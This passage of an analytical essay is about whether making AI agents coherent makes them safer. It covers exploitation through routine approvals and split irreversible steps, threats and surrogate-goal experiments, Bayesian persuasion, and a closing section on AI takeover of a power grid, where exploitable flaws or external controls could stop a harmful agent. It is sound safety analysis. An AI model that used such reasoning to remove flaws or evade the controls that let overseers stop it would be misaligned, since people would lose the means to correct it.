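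Approval also becomes routine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking more often than new users did, although they also interrupted it more. An exploiter could send hundreds of harmless requests before the one that matters, or divide an irreversible step into parts that look reversible. If the owner saves time by having another AI approve requests, that AI may share the agent's weaknesses, as Claudius's manager did.

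### Easier ways to harm a coherent agent

Someone who wanted to ruin the hospital's agent would probably start with a method that also works on coherent agents, such as sending a false invoice, selling it contaminated fuel or threatening to damage the generators. Making the agent coherent may therefore remove very little of the danger. If five attacks in 100 rely on incoherence and four of those five attackers would switch to another method, completely removing the incoherence would prevent one attack in 100.

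Threats are a good example, because giving in can be the coherent choice. If a threat has probability *q* of being real and would cause harm *h*, paying *x* to prevent it is worthwhile when

q × h > x

An agent that considers only the present case will pay $5,000 to avoid what it sees as a 50% chance of $20,000 in damage.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to reduce the harm from threats without making the agent refuse them. The owner tells the agent to care about something harmless, such as whether the other party burns its own money, exactly as much as it cares about real damage. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business can then threaten to burn $100 instead. This works only if the person making the threat believes the agent really cares about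 the burning.

Suppose an agent gives up $5,000 in response to 40% of threats, and each threat it refuses leads to $20,000 in damage. On average, a threat costs the owner

0.4 × $5,000 + 0.6 × $20,000 = $14,000

If every threat were instead a threat to burn money, the agent would still give in 40% of the time, but a refusal would cost the owner nothing, so the average loss would fall to $2,000.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. Simply explaining the extra goal to a model worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. In one, the researchers retrained the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. In the other, they used three separate requests to have the model check whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, turn that threat into an ordinary one, and respond to the new version.

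The extra goal could give others a new way to exploit the agent if the agent also wasted its owner's resources on preventing money from burning when nobody had made a threat. In a separate set of situations without threats, the three-request method changed the models' behaviour by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the retrained models.

Early in the project, Oesterheld and colleagues also found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, which the victim has no reason to care about, as readily as to real ones. For example, someone might threaten to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the victim suspends a political campaign. The researchers suspect that models learn this from text in which people nearly always make threats their victims care about. They had to instruct the models to ignore pointless threats. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4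 and others of that period, so newer ones may behave differently.

Giving in to a pointless threat is a dominated choice, because the agent gives up something it values to prevent something it doesn't care about. Making the agent coherent would protect it from pointless threats, which anyone can invent, and leave it exposed only to people who can do real damage.

An honest person who controls what information a coherent agent gets can also steer it. Economists call one form of this Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 out of 100 laboratories are safe, and the virus agent approves any laboratory it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. A consultant designs an inspection that passes all 30 safe laboratories and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The agent knows how the inspection works, so it correctly concludes that each laboratory that passes is 50% likely to be safe. It approves all 60, including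 the 30 unsafe ones. With a fully accurate inspection, it would have approved only the 30 safe ones.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee that two agents will reach a deal that benefits both. Suppose a seller has an item it doesn't need, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the buyer would pay up to $10 and a 30% chance that the buyer would pay only up to $6. Asking for $10 earns the seller $7 on average, while asking for $6 earns $6. So the seller asks for $10, and 30% of the time there is no sale, even though both sides would have gained from one at $5. The same kind of failure can lead to war between armed states. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that more capable AI may not solve this problem by default, because the problem comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

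All this is a good argument against relying on coherence for safety, but it applies much less to the other safeguards. A spending cap limits what an agent can lose to a money pump, a threat or a false invoice. A person who has to approve a shipment may notice that something is wrong, whatever led the agent to request it. An owner with a limited budget will usually get more protection from these controls than from trying to remove every inconsistency. Fixing a flaw deserves priority when the fix is cheap and many copies of the agent share the flaw. It also helps against schemes that use only truthful offers, which a fraud check would miss.

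### When a flaw is useful

Everything so far assumes that the agent is worth protecting. If an AI were trying to take control of a country's power grid, its opponents might exploit a flaw to drain the money it needed for computing power, or to lead it by small steps to a less damaging plan. Even if nobody exploited the flaw, an AI that wasted 30% of its resources on repeatedly returning to where it started would have 43% more for its plans once it stopped.

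Repair could therefore make such an agent more dangerous. Let *h* be the chance that an agent has harmful aims, *B* the benefit of repairing it if it doesn't, and *H* the harm it would do if it does. Let *s* be the chance that its opponents could use the flaw to prevent that harm. Repair is worthwhile on average if

(1 − h) × B > h × s × H

Suppose *B* is $1 million and *H* is $1 billion. If the flaw gives the opponents a 10% chance of stopping the agent, repairing it is worthwhile only if the chance of harmful aims is below about 1%. If the flaw gives them only a 0.1% chance, that threshold rises to 50%.

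The lower figure for *s* seems more realistic in most cases. The opponents would have to find the flaw and use it before the AI repaired itself, and they might have only one chance. Other people could use the flaw too, perhaps to steer the AI towards something worse. Incoherence doesn't necessarily make an AI weak, since people often sabotage their own plans but still have the power to decide whether gorillas survive. An AI with conflicting goals could also be hard to predict.

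Developers might build in such a flaw as a safety measure. Arbital calls this possible but difficult, since training or the agent itself might remove the flaw. Arbital also advises developers not to let safety depend on an advanced agent becoming coherent, and the same caution applies to relying on it to stay incoherent.

Controls outside the agent are useful whether its aims are good or bad. A spending cap, for example, protects a well-meaning agent from exploiters and limits what a harmful one can buy. Developers who are unsure of an agent's aims can therefore put such controls in place first and postpone any repair that would mainly make the agent better at getting what it wants.
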